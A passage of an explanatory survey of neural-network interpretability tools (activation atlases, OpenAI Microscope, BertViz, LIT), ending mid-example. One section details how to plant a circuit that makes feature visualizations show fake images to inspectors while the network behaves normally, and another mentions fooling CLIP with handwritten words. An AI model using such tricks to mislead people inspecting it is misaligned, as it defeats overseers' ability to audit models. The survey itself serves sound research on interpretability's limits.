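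The atlas also doesn't show how a layer combines its channels. A layer can mix its few hundred channels in an enormous number of ways, but the atlas shows only the mixtures that occurred, not what they have in common or which new ones are possible. For example, a user can see a cell for sand with water but can't tell which channels it shares with the cells for sand and for water. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) proposes a narrower atlas that maps only what contributes to one chosen feature.

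UMAP lays out each atlas independently, so animals may be on the left in one layer's atlas and on the right in the next. This makes it hard to compare atlases of different layers, or of two slightly different models. Carter and colleagues considered this one reason the atlases were inadequate for helping researchers improve their models.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari still compared atlases by looking at which groups were present instead of where they were. They trained two networks to recognize handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its last hidden layer and one with 2,048. Both were 99.0 percent accurate. The wide network's atlas had separate groups for 4s with a closed top and 7s with a crossbar, which the narrow network's atlas lacked. Synthesized images for single neurons in the wide network were uninterpretable, so a page of neuron icons would not have shown these groups.

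They then used other image data to check whether wide layers held more usable information. They retrained only the final layer of each network for a new task. The wider networks did much better at it, although width had made almost no difference to accuracy on the original task.

### Smooth paths and false gaps

Carter and colleagues traced several paths across the mixed4c atlas. Along one, the images change from water to beach to rocky cliffs. Along another, a single person gradually becomes a crowd. The researchers drew these paths on the finished map and cautioned that they didn't know how the paths ran through the original activation space. The second path therefore doesn't establish that the network represents the number of people as a steady movement in one direction.

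A flat map can't preserve every relationship between activations. At most three points on a page can all be the same distance from one another, while 513 points can in a space of 512 dimensions. If a layer has many groups of activations that are all equally different, the program has to put some of them side by side and others far apart, and the choice has no meaning. Two neighbouring cells on the map may therefore have averages that are far apart in the original space.

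t-SNE can also place points far apart on the map when they were close together in the original space. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, found that when one extra point moves gradually through the original space and the rest of the map stays fixed, its position on the map can jump. In one test, they drew 500 points from two overlapping clouds and varied perplexity, a t-SNE setting that is roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. At a perplexity of 50, t-SNE pushed points from the overlap to the edges of two clusters, which made the clouds look more distinct than they were. At 5, it broke the clouds into many small fragments. The original points were already two-dimensional, so the distortion didn't come from reducing the number of dimensions.

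De Bodt and colleagues found a similar effect in maps of human genetic data, where a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. In their maps of cells from developing brain tissue, UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasized separate clusters, while other methods showed continuous development. The gaps between the atlas's "peninsulas" could likewise be partly due to the layout.

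Sizes and distances are also unreliable. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the plot showed them at about the same size. With perplexity set to 2, t-SNE produced dramatic clumps from 500 points of random noise. Johnson later worked on the atlases, and the atlas article warns that the result can be very sensitive to the settings.

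One precaution is to make the map several times with different settings and see which neighbours stay together. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) also advises testing by experiment any conclusion drawn from a UMAP picture. The baseball patch was such a test, but the activation atlas article reports none for the paths. The same advice applies to later maps of features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions.

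### Whether people read the images alike

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts see the same things in an atlas. The researchers made atlases for a vision transformer that classified stained tissue from cancer patients. Four pathologists independently named the tissue in each image. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

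Kappa was 0.75 on real images and 0.58 on the atlas for nine types of tissue from colorectal cancer slides. It reached 0.82 on an atlas of five cancer types when the pathologists' labels were merged into broad groups, but was 0.11 on an atlas of eleven types counted separately. The pathologists also agreed less on real images of these cancers, so Gustav and colleagues attributed the decline to tissues that are hard to tell apart, not to the atlas method. They treated agreement as a sign that people interpret the images consistently, not as proof that the images explain the model's decisions.

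The study also checked labels calculated by attribution, much like those in the 2019 atlases. For the nine tissue types and the broad cancer groups, these labels matched the pathologists' answers about as well as those answers matched one another.

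## OpenAI Microscope: a public page for every neuron (2020)

An activation atlas shows mixtures of channels, and a reader who notices something odd in one has no simple way to tell a colleague which channels to look at. OpenAI designed its next tool, Microscope, around single neurons. The website opened in April 2020 and gave each neuron in a small set of image networks its own page, with pre-made pictures and a web address that anyone could share. As in the Distill articles, a "neuron" on Microscope was usually a whole channel.

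OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Microscope covered eight networks, then gave the number as nine a few paragraphs later. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) repeated the figure of eight, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* (2020) repeated nine. The networks included AlexNet, ResNet v2 and GoogLeNet, which the site called InceptionV1. Together they had hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the collection contained millions of images.

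### What a neuron's page showed

Visitors chose a layer or neuron, then a technique for viewing it. OpenAI compared these choices to pointing a microscope and picking a lens (InfoQ, 2020). For a single neuron, the main displays were an image generated by gradient ascent and the pieces of training images that activated the neuron most.

Some pages also had synthetic tuning curves, a method from neuroscience. A neuroscientist might show an animal bars tilted at different angles and record how strongly one brain cell responds to each. Microscope's plots showed how strongly a neuron in the network responded to artificial test patterns. They showed how its activation fell as the pattern moved away from the one that activated it most, which a page of its strongest images can't show. But the designer has to guess which property to vary, which is easy for lines and curves and harder for a dog's head.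 For the dog's head, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Zoom In* rendering a 3D model from different angles.

Anyone could already make the synthesized images with Lucid, the software library behind the Distill articles, but OpenAI argued that this was tedious and that covering networks systematically could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. Microscope stored the images, so OpenAI did the computing once and every later visitor used the results. OpenAI estimated that this cut the time to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds. It also let people without much computing power take part.

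In exchange, visitors lost most of the control that earlier tools offered. They couldn't hold an object up to a camera, as in the Deep Visualization Toolbox, or switch neurons off, as in GANPaint. To study a different network, they had to use Lucid.

### Checking a claim by following links

The announcement illustrates the value of links with a claim that one researcher might make to another, that InceptionV1 4c:447 (channel 447 in the layer mixed4c) detects cars and is built from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Microscope let a sceptical reader click on three links instead of loading the right network, finding the three channels and synthesizing their images. Even loading the right network could go wrong, because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation.

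The three pages showed whether the neurons responded to cars, wheels and windows, but checking the claim that the network built the car neuron from the other two also required the weights between them. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) still described weights as something Microscope would show "soon".

*Zoom In*, which appeared a month before Microscope opened, provided the missing evidence. In a convolutional network, the weights that connect two channels form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. When the earlier channel fires at a position, it raises the later channel's activation if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Olah and colleagues found that the car neuron responds to wheels at the bottom of its grid and windows at the top. They called a group of neurons and the weights between them a circuit, and in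 their Circuits project they set out to explain networks one circuit at a time.

The same example also shows a problem with cataloguing neurons. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of making another pure car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. But a visitor who follows the car signal from page to page arrives at a set of dog detectors. Connections between such neurons are also hard to interpret, because if two neurons have five meanings each, the same weights represent 25 possible connections between meanings.

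### A few networks in depth

OpenAI called the networks "model organisms", after the few species, such as fruit flies, that biologists study in detail so that their findings build on one another. Focusing on a few networks was also partly a practical choice. According to the site's text, quoted in The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020), each network had idiosyncrasies, and making everything work smoothly was harder than expected.

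Olah and colleagues conjectured that different networks learn similar features and circuits. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it covered only a couple of simple features in convolutional networks.

Researchers have continued to study InceptionV1. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) examined how the network's parallel branches specialize in different features. He used features learned by a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons because single neurons are often polysemantic.

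### An unexpected detector

OpenAI said fast browsing helped its researchers discover high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth, as at the edge of a sharply focused animal against a blurred background. They come in families whose members respond to different orientations, and they seem to help the network find the boundaries of objects.

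*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that people had expected curve detectors, which researchers had already found in the visual cortex of animals. Nobody had predicted the high-low detectors, which at first confused Olah and colleagues. That surprise is a good argument for showing pictures of every neuron. A method that matches neurons to a list of labels, as in *GAN Dissection*, can't name a feature that isn't on the list, but a person browsing pictures may notice that several odd ones are rotated versions of one another.

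The same six people built Microscope and wrote *Zoom In*, and they had found these detectors before the site opened to the public. The example is therefore evidence that quick access to pictures helped experts who were also studying the weights, but weaker evidence that outside visitors would make discoveries from the pages alone.

### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In March 2021 OpenAI added CLIP, a network it had trained to match images with text from the internet, to Microscope. Gabriel Goh, who led the research, worked with Michael Petrov to add it, according to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). The site now had synthesized images, dataset examples and a text version of feature visualization for every neuron in CLIP RN50x4, a mid-sized version of the network.

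Some of these neurons, which OpenAI called multimodal neurons, responded to the same idea in several forms. One fired for a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. OpenAI compared it to a neuron Quiroga and colleagues had found in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

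As with the baseball in the activation atlas, researchers could use the displays to find ways to fool the network. Neuron 1330 responded to piggy banks and also to the text "$$$". When the researchers used dollar signs to make this neuron fire, CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank. An attack could be made with just pen and paper, because photographs of handwritten words often fooled CLIP too.

Other neurons had offensive associations. One linked the Middle East with terrorism, and another fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI suggested that interpretability tools could help people notice some of these problems before they use a system. Finding such an association in a neuron doesn't show how often it affects the network's output, but testers then know what to look for.

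The neuron pages also had gaps, because a site with one page per neuron has no page for a combination of neurons. CLIP could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no "San Francisco" neuron. They suspected that CLIP stored the information in a combination of neurons or in some more complex form.

The number of meanings on each page was also debatable. OpenAI considered most neurons in this version of CLIP readily interpretable, while Fortune (2021) noted that many fired for several different categories. Both descriptions can be true, because a viewer may regard a spider, the word "spider" and Spider-Man as three things or as one theme. The researchers also had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives no clear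 reason for this.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later reported multimodal neurons in a transformer trained only on text before researchers connected it to images. Changing these neurons' activations could remove a concept from the system's captions. Microscope's pages gave users no way to directly test whether a neuron affects the output like this.

### Testing the pictures

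The main display on a Microscope page was the synthesized image. The best evidence on how well such images inform people comes from Borowski and colleagues' experiments on InceptionV1. Participants predicted a channel's response to photographs better after seeing real examples than after seeing synthesized images. In each trial of the first experiment, one side showed images that strongly activated the channel, and the other showed images that activated it least. Without any reference images, participants' accuracy was close to chance.

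The gap was wider when the second experiment repeated this arrangement, with 72 percent accuracy for synthesized images and 91 percent for real ones. The tests were also fairly easy, because participants chose between two photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. Accuracy might be lower for photographs with more similar activations.

Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' accuracy between channels that researchers had picked for their clarity and randomly selected ones. This was reassuring for a complete catalogue, since sceptics had worried that published feature visualizations looked clear only because researchers had chosen the best ones. Participants did better when they saw the least activating images along with the most activating ones, particularly with real photographs, and three mentioned that the least activating images had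 been important to their decisions.

Microscope displayed synthesized images and real examples together, so a visitor could use each to check the other. Zimmermann and colleagues later tested a similar mixture, of five real and four synthesized images, in an experiment where people judged which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activated a channel more. With 50 crowdsourced participants in each condition, those who saw the mixture did no better than those who saw only real or only synthesized images.

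Borowski's participants could succeed by noticing that one of the photographs generally resembled the reference images. Zimmermann's participants had to work out which part of a particular photograph mattered, and the images helped much less. For that task, attribution on the photograph itself seems more useful than another picture of what the neuron responds to in general.

### How to fool a feature visualization

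*Don't trust your eyes*, the 2023 paper on networks whose synthesized images had become misleading, raises a different problem, because no amount of skill in reading an image helps if the image has nothing to do with the neuron's normal behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues built such a case by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose one neuron, F, detects feathers and another, D, detects donuts. A new unit, E, looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image. The distinction is easy to learn because feature visualization starts from noise and never looks like a photograph on the way. The rest of the circuit amounts to

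B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the subtraction forces B to zero and A equals F. The unit A behaves like an ordinary feather detector. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces a donut. By repeating this circuit, the researchers could mix up the visualizations of a whole layer, and by replacing D with a fixed pattern they could make a unit display any picture they liked. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

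They also found a way to do without the detector E. Synthesized images usually produce much larger activations than any photograph does, so the researchers gave another network, ResNet-50, extra units that stayed at zero on photographs and became active only at these extreme levels. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical synthesized images, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

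Both tricks require control over the network, and nobody has suggested that the public networks in Microscope were manipulated this way. The danger arises when a company with a reason to hide something gives a regulator a network to inspect. Real examples aren't a complete safeguard either. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and colleagues showing that people can manipulate those too.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to unaltered networks. Without strong assumptions about the network, a user can't be guaranteed to predict from a feature visualization even whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Even a perfect visualization shows at most the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, and many different functions share those two points but differ everywhere else. Borowski's participants predicted the behaviour of real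 channels well above chance, so trained networks are evidently more regular than the worst case the proof covers, but a visitor can't tell from an image which neurons are the exceptions.

### The case for curve detectors

The Circuits researchers didn't rest their claims on synthesized images alone. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, and only some of it was available on a Microscope page when the site opened:

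| Evidence | Finding for curve detectors | On a Microscope page |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | The synthesized images contain curves | Yes |
| Dataset examples | The strongest images contain curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones contain imperfect curves | The strongest images |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate the neurons strongly, but straight lines and sharp corners don't | On some pages |
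| Joint tuning | As an image rotates, one neuron stops firing and the next in the family starts | No |
| Incoming weights | The weights describe a way of assembling curves from smaller curves and lines | No |
| Outgoing weights | Later neurons use the curve detectors to find circles and spirals | No |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights that researchers set by hand reproduce much of the behaviour | No |

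These kinds of evidence can fail for different reasons, so an error in one is unlikely to affect all of them. The handwritten circuit doesn't depend on a person interpreting a picture. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that artificial neurons built by hand responded much like the learned ones to curves of many sizes and orientations. Reading the weights would probably also expose a fooling circuit, since its extra units and connections would be visible.

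Nick Cammarata and colleagues investigated one of these neurons, 3b:379, in detail. Because a neuron might respond to something else when it fires weakly, they looked at images from its whole range of activations. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. His labels matched the activations well at the top of the range. Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly were of clocks. Attribution showed that it was responding to their curved edges, though a visitor could have concluded from the images that it detects clocks.

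Lower in the range, the evidence was less tidy. The neuron fired on about 11 percent of the inputs, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases had no curve that Cammarata had noticed. The researchers argued that strong activations deserve more weight because they have more effect on later layers. They multiplied each activation by how often it occurs:

contribution of activation a = a × p(a)

For example, if a neuron outputs 1 on 100 images and 50 on four images, the four strong cases contribute 200 in total and the 100 weak ones contribute 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the neuron's output. The researchers thought much of the rest came from curves too subtle to spot by eye, and attribution revealed such curves in many images. A sceptic could object that this uses one interpretability method to explain away the failures of another.

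Drawn curves allowed a more controlled test, because the researchers knew exactly what was in each image. Some activated the neuron 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, as expected of a curve detector. But barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron was more fragile than its synthesized image suggests.

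Cammarata and colleagues had expected to study the curve neurons for a week, but they spent months on a family of ten. They still thought that a synthesized image and dataset examples, which Microscope showed in seconds, were together strong evidence of a neuron's main function. They said they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. For nearly all of the site's hundreds of thousands of neurons, nobody had done the slower work needed to confirm such a first impression.

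## BertViz: drawing attention between words (2019)

Microscope gave each neuron in an image network its own page. That format suits attention heads less well, because a head has a weight for every pair of tokens, such as how much "its" draws on "dog", rather than a single activation for a piece of text. A display therefore has to show which words the head connects.

Researchers had drawn such connections before the transformer existed, for translation networks that used attention to relate each word of the translation to words of the source. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) reproduces an early example, a grid with English words as columns, French words as rows and a shade of grey for each attention weight. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018), a debugging tool for translation networks, instead drew weighted lines between the words and left out the weakest ones to reduce clutter.

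In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer and suggested that attention might also make models easier to interpret. Google's blog post about the design, *Transformer* (2017), gives an example using two sentences to be translated into French. In one, "it" refers to an animal, and in the other to a street. French needs a different pronoun for each, and the network chose correctly both times. In one of the network's steps, the attention from "it" to the two nouns reflected this choice. Google Research thought this shed some light on how the network chose.

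Llion Jones, one of the transformer's designers, built an interactive display of attention for Tensor2Tensor, a Google software library. The display showed one layer at a time and overlaid the attention patterns of several heads. Jones made it for translation models, in which one half processes the source sentence and the other produces the translation.

Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center extended Jones's tool into BertViz, an open-source program that runs in a notebook. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) adapts the display to GPT-2, which has only a decoder for generating text, and to BERT, a Google model with only an encoder, in which each token can draw on words both before and after it. It also adds two views, one showing every head at once and the other showing how a head computes its attention weights.

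### How a head calculates its weights

An attention head turns each token's vector into three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the first draws on the second. The value is the information that passes between them. For the token at position i, the calculation is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

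outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of entries in a query or key, which is 64 in the models Vig used. The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The first line is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result, αᵢⱼ, is the attention weight from token i to token j. In GPT-2 the sums cover only the tokens up to position i, while in BERT they cover the whole input.

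Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, the number of entries in each vector. If the entries are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product of two vectors has a variance of d. With large scores, the softmax gives almost all the weight to one token, and small changes in the scores barely affect its output. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this made training harder.

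### The three views

The head view, which closely follows Jones's design, shows the text twice, in two columns side by side. Lines connect each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with heavier lines for larger attention weights. Each head has its own colour, and the user can choose a layer, turn heads on and off, or select one token to see only its lines. For "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one GPT-2 head connects each word to the word before it. Another spreads its attention roughly evenly over all the earlier words except the first. Other heads pick out items in a list, acronyms or matching brackets.

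The model view shows all the heads at once, as a grid of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The large version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, so a single input produces 384 attention patterns. The thumbnails are too small to show words, but they show the shape of each pattern, and the user can click one to enlarge it.

In this view, many GPT-2 heads directed all their attention to the first token. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, interpreted this as a null pattern, which a head produces when the text contains nothing of the kind it responds to. The weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero. A user who took heavy lines to mean importance would conclude that "The" was the most important word in the sentence. Vig suggested giving models a special position to receive this attention,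 which would separate it from real attention to the first word, though he didn't know whether the change would improve their performance.

The neuron view follows the calculation for one selected token from left to right. Its "neurons" are the entries of the query and key vectors, not feed-forward neurons. Suppose the text so far is "Dogs chase their", the user selects "their", and the vectors have only four entries. With the invented query (2, 1, 0, −1), the columns would contain:

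| Token | Key k | q × k, entry by entry | q · k | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 1, 3, −1) | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.67 |
| chase | (0, 1, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0 | 0.09 |
| their | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |

Since d is 4, the program divides each dot product by √d, or 2, before applying the softmax, so the scores are 2, 0 and 1. The weight for "Dogs" is e² / (e² + e⁰ + e¹), or about 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. Without the division it would have been 0.87.

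BertViz colours positive entries blue and negative ones orange, with stronger colours for larger numbers. The middle column shows which entries produced a weight. The largest number in the key for "Dogs" is the 3, but it has no effect because the query has a zero there. The first entry adds 2 to the scores of both "Dogs" and "their", so the second and fourth entries put "Dogs" ahead.

None of the views shows the value vectors, which Vig left for future work. The head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so the weight alone doesn't show how much a word contributes to the output. If the value for "Dogs" were (0.1, 0) and the value for "chase" were (10, 0), "Dogs" would contribute 0.067 to the first entry of the output and "chase" 0.9, even though the line to "Dogs" is much heavier. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions later work by Kobayashi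 and colleagues that corrects for this by accounting for the size of the transformed vectors.

According to the BertViz project page, the head and model views work with most models from Hugging Face, a widely used source of public models, but slow down on long texts and large models. The neuron view works only with modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, because the ordinary versions don't output their queries and keys.

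### What Vig found with it

Vig gave one example for each view. For the head view, he had the smallest GPT-2 continue two texts that differed only in a pronoun. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the model's continuation implied that "She" was the nurse. When "He" replaced "She", the continuation implied that the doctor was speaking. One head seemed to link pronouns to the people they referred to. Its attention from "She" went strongly to "nurse", while its attention from "He" went more to "doctor". Vig concluded that the model might encode gender bias and that this head might be a source of it.

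The model view example ran BERT on two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug". Heads that connect one sentence to the other have a cross-hatched thumbnail, which makes them easy to find in the grid. Vig suggested that these heads would be useful for studying how a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Vig used the neuron view to examine the GPT-2 head that spread its attention over earlier words, and found that it faded gradually with distance. The queries were nearly identical at every position except the first, which suggested that the pattern hardly depended on the words themselves. Only a few entries of the q × k column shrank or became more negative with distance, so those entries seemed to produce the fading. Vig proposed that changing them could adjust how far back the head attends, perhaps farther for a scientific text than for a children's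 story.

These examples show what a user can notice, but Vig didn't test any of them by changing the model. He didn't check whether the pronoun head affected GPT-2's continuations, whether the cross-hatched heads helped BERT compare sentences, or whether editing the few entries changed the fading. The pronoun case is therefore weaker evidence than the baseball patch from the activation atlases.

Each display also covers only one input. A companion paper, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), presents the views as ways to visualize individual inputs. A head that links "She" to "nurse" in one text could do something else in another. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes a later tool that aims to create an "attention atlas" by mapping queries and keys together, so that a user can look for a head's general patterns.

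### Does attention explain a prediction?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, published four months before Vig's June 2019 paper, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the practice of reading attention weights as reasons for a model's predictions. They studied recurrent networks in which a single attention layer averaged the vectors at all the words into one, and a final layer turned that average into a prediction.

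Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For film reviews, attention agreed with the gradients at an average of 0.37 and with deletion at about 0.3. The averages for gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, the figure for film reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was lower in recurrent networks because the vector at each word also carried information from the other words.

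They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also used optimization to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In a negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the network's attention was largely on "waste". The new weights moved it to "was", but the score stayed at 0.01, a confident negative. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible for the same prediction. There were exceptions, such as a network that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

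Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but objected to the second. The parts of a network that calculate its attention weights are trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, and hadn't shown that any trained network would produce them. The search also had a great deal of freedom, because an average film review has 179 tokens, each with its own weight, but only one score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

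They proposed four tests of their own. In the first, they gave every word the same weight. Accuracy hardly fell on two sets of news articles, which left little to explain about the attention in those networks. In the second, they trained networks from eight random starting points to see how much that alone changed the attention. For patients without diabetes, the attention varied widely, so the differences Jain and Wallace had found there were less striking.

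The third test used the weights as a guide for a simpler network that saw each word without its neighbours. If the weights had picked out useful words, they should help this network too. The fourth was to train a complete network that made nearly the same predictions as the original while its attention differed as much as possible:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention different. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights from this adversarial network as another guide in the third test. The scores below are F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and takes both missed cases and false alarms into account:

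| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide for both tasks, and the adversarial ones were far worse. Trained attention had therefore captured something about which words were useful. But on a task about types of anaemia, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals.

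The fourth test also supported part of Jain and Wallace's case. On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train networks that predicted as well as the originals with substantially different attention, although for most datasets it was harder to change the attention without changing the predictions than the earlier experiment had suggested. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what people want from an explanation. Attention can give an account that is plausible (it makes sense to a person) but not faithful (it doesn't accurately describe how the network reached the prediction).

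The first paper gives BertViz users a reason not to read a heavy line as "this word caused the output", and the second gives them a reason not to dismiss the line as arbitrary. Neither paper tested transformers, but caution seems at least as necessary there. In the recurrent networks they tested, one attention layer fed directly into the prediction. In BERT or GPT-2, a line belongs to one head among many, and the information it carries can go unused or be transformed in later layers. Earlier layers may also have mixed information from "doctor" into the vector at "nurse", so a line to "nurse" doesn't necessarily reflect that word's meaning alone.

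Vig acknowledged in 2019, citing Jain and Wallace, that attention might be of limited use in explaining individual predictions. The BertViz page now has a section headed 'Attention as "explanation"?', which recommends other methods for tracing how the input affects a prediction. It refers users to Ecco and to the Language Interpretability Tool, which also displays attention.

The dispute continued after 2019. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports human studies of how well attention-based explanations helped people understand a model, and its title states its conclusion. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that the usefulness of attention depends heavily on the task, and notes that both 2019 papers relied mainly on experiments rather than mathematical analysis.

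### Adding interventions

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to, shows how little an attention pattern can reveal about an outcome. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received an average of 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These averages give no sign that the models failed by attending to the forbidden word and overlooking "Do not", but they are taken over heads and could hide a difference in a few of them. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal, which shows where information can flow but not directly whether the model uses it.

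Researchers now commonly use attention patterns to choose which heads to test, and then intervene on those heads. They can set a head's output to zero (ablation) or replace it with the same head's output on another text (activation patching). In Vig's example, a researcher could run GPT-2 on the "She" text, insert the pronoun head's output from the "He" text, and measure whether the model becomes more likely to continue as if the doctor were speaking. An increase would show that the head affects the continuation. The head may still carry the information even if nothing changes, because other heads can carry it too, so the researcher would have to change several heads together.

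BertViz does not let users modify attention or edit individual neurons. Vig hoped to add these features in a later version, and noted that a few earlier tools, including Seq2Seq-Vis, already let users change attention.

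## The Language Interpretability Tool: testing a model on many examples at once (2020)

BertViz shows attention for one text at a time, so a user can't see whether a model handles a thousand similar texts the same way or how often it gets them wrong. Google Research released the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) for this kind of question. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) wanted it to help users find out why a model made a prediction, when it performs poorly, and what happens when they change the input in a controlled way.

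A LIT user starts from a dataset, finds the examples that the model gets wrong, and tries to work out why, whereas a visitor to Microscope started from a neuron and looked at the images that activated it. Most of LIT's displays concern the model's inputs and outputs, and it has no pages for neurons.

The tool grew out of the What-If Tool, an earlier Google program for testing models without looking inside them. Wexler and Tenney (2020) write in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* that people often needed a separate software package for each analysis technique. LIT put the techniques on one web page and connected them.

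### Linked panels

The page consists of panels, which the developers called modules. The main ones are:

| Panel | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Data table | Every example in the dataset, with search, sorting and filters |
| Embedding projector | A map with a point for each example, placed according to a vector from inside the model |
| Datapoint editor | The text of one example, which the user can change |
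| Salience maps | The words of one example, coloured by their estimated importance to the prediction |
| Attention | The attention weights of each head |
| Metrics | Accuracy and other scores, for the whole dataset or part of it |
| Confusion matrix | How many examples of each class the model assigned to each class |
| Scalar plot | Examples arranged by a number, such as the model's score |

A selection in one panel carries over to the others. If a user circles a cluster in the embedding projector, the data table lists its texts and the metrics panel shows the model's accuracy on them. The projector uses methods such as UMAP, so its clusters may be artefacts of the layout, as in an activation atlas, but the user can at least read the texts to see whether they have anything in common.

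Panels such as the salience maps display a single example. Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), which helped build LIT, calls this example the "primary selection" in its user guide, to distinguish it from the "current selection", which can contain many examples. A user can also save a selection as a named "slice" and return to it later.

Slices matter because an overall score can hide a weakness. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, but only 20 of the 50 sarcastic ones. Its accuracy is 90 percent overall and 40 percent on the sarcastic slice. The user still has to think of sarcasm, or notice it among the errors, before LIT can calculate the second number.

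### How LIT scores words

LIT offers several ways to calculate salience. PAIR's *Components and Features* gives the two simplest, which for the token at position i amount to

gradient norm = ‖∂y/∂xᵢ‖

gradient-dot-input = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector that represents the token at the model's input, and y is the score for the class the user wants to explain. The first formula measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in the token's vector. The second is the attribution rule from "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", applied to words. An invented example with two-number vectors shows the difference, with y as the score for "positive review":

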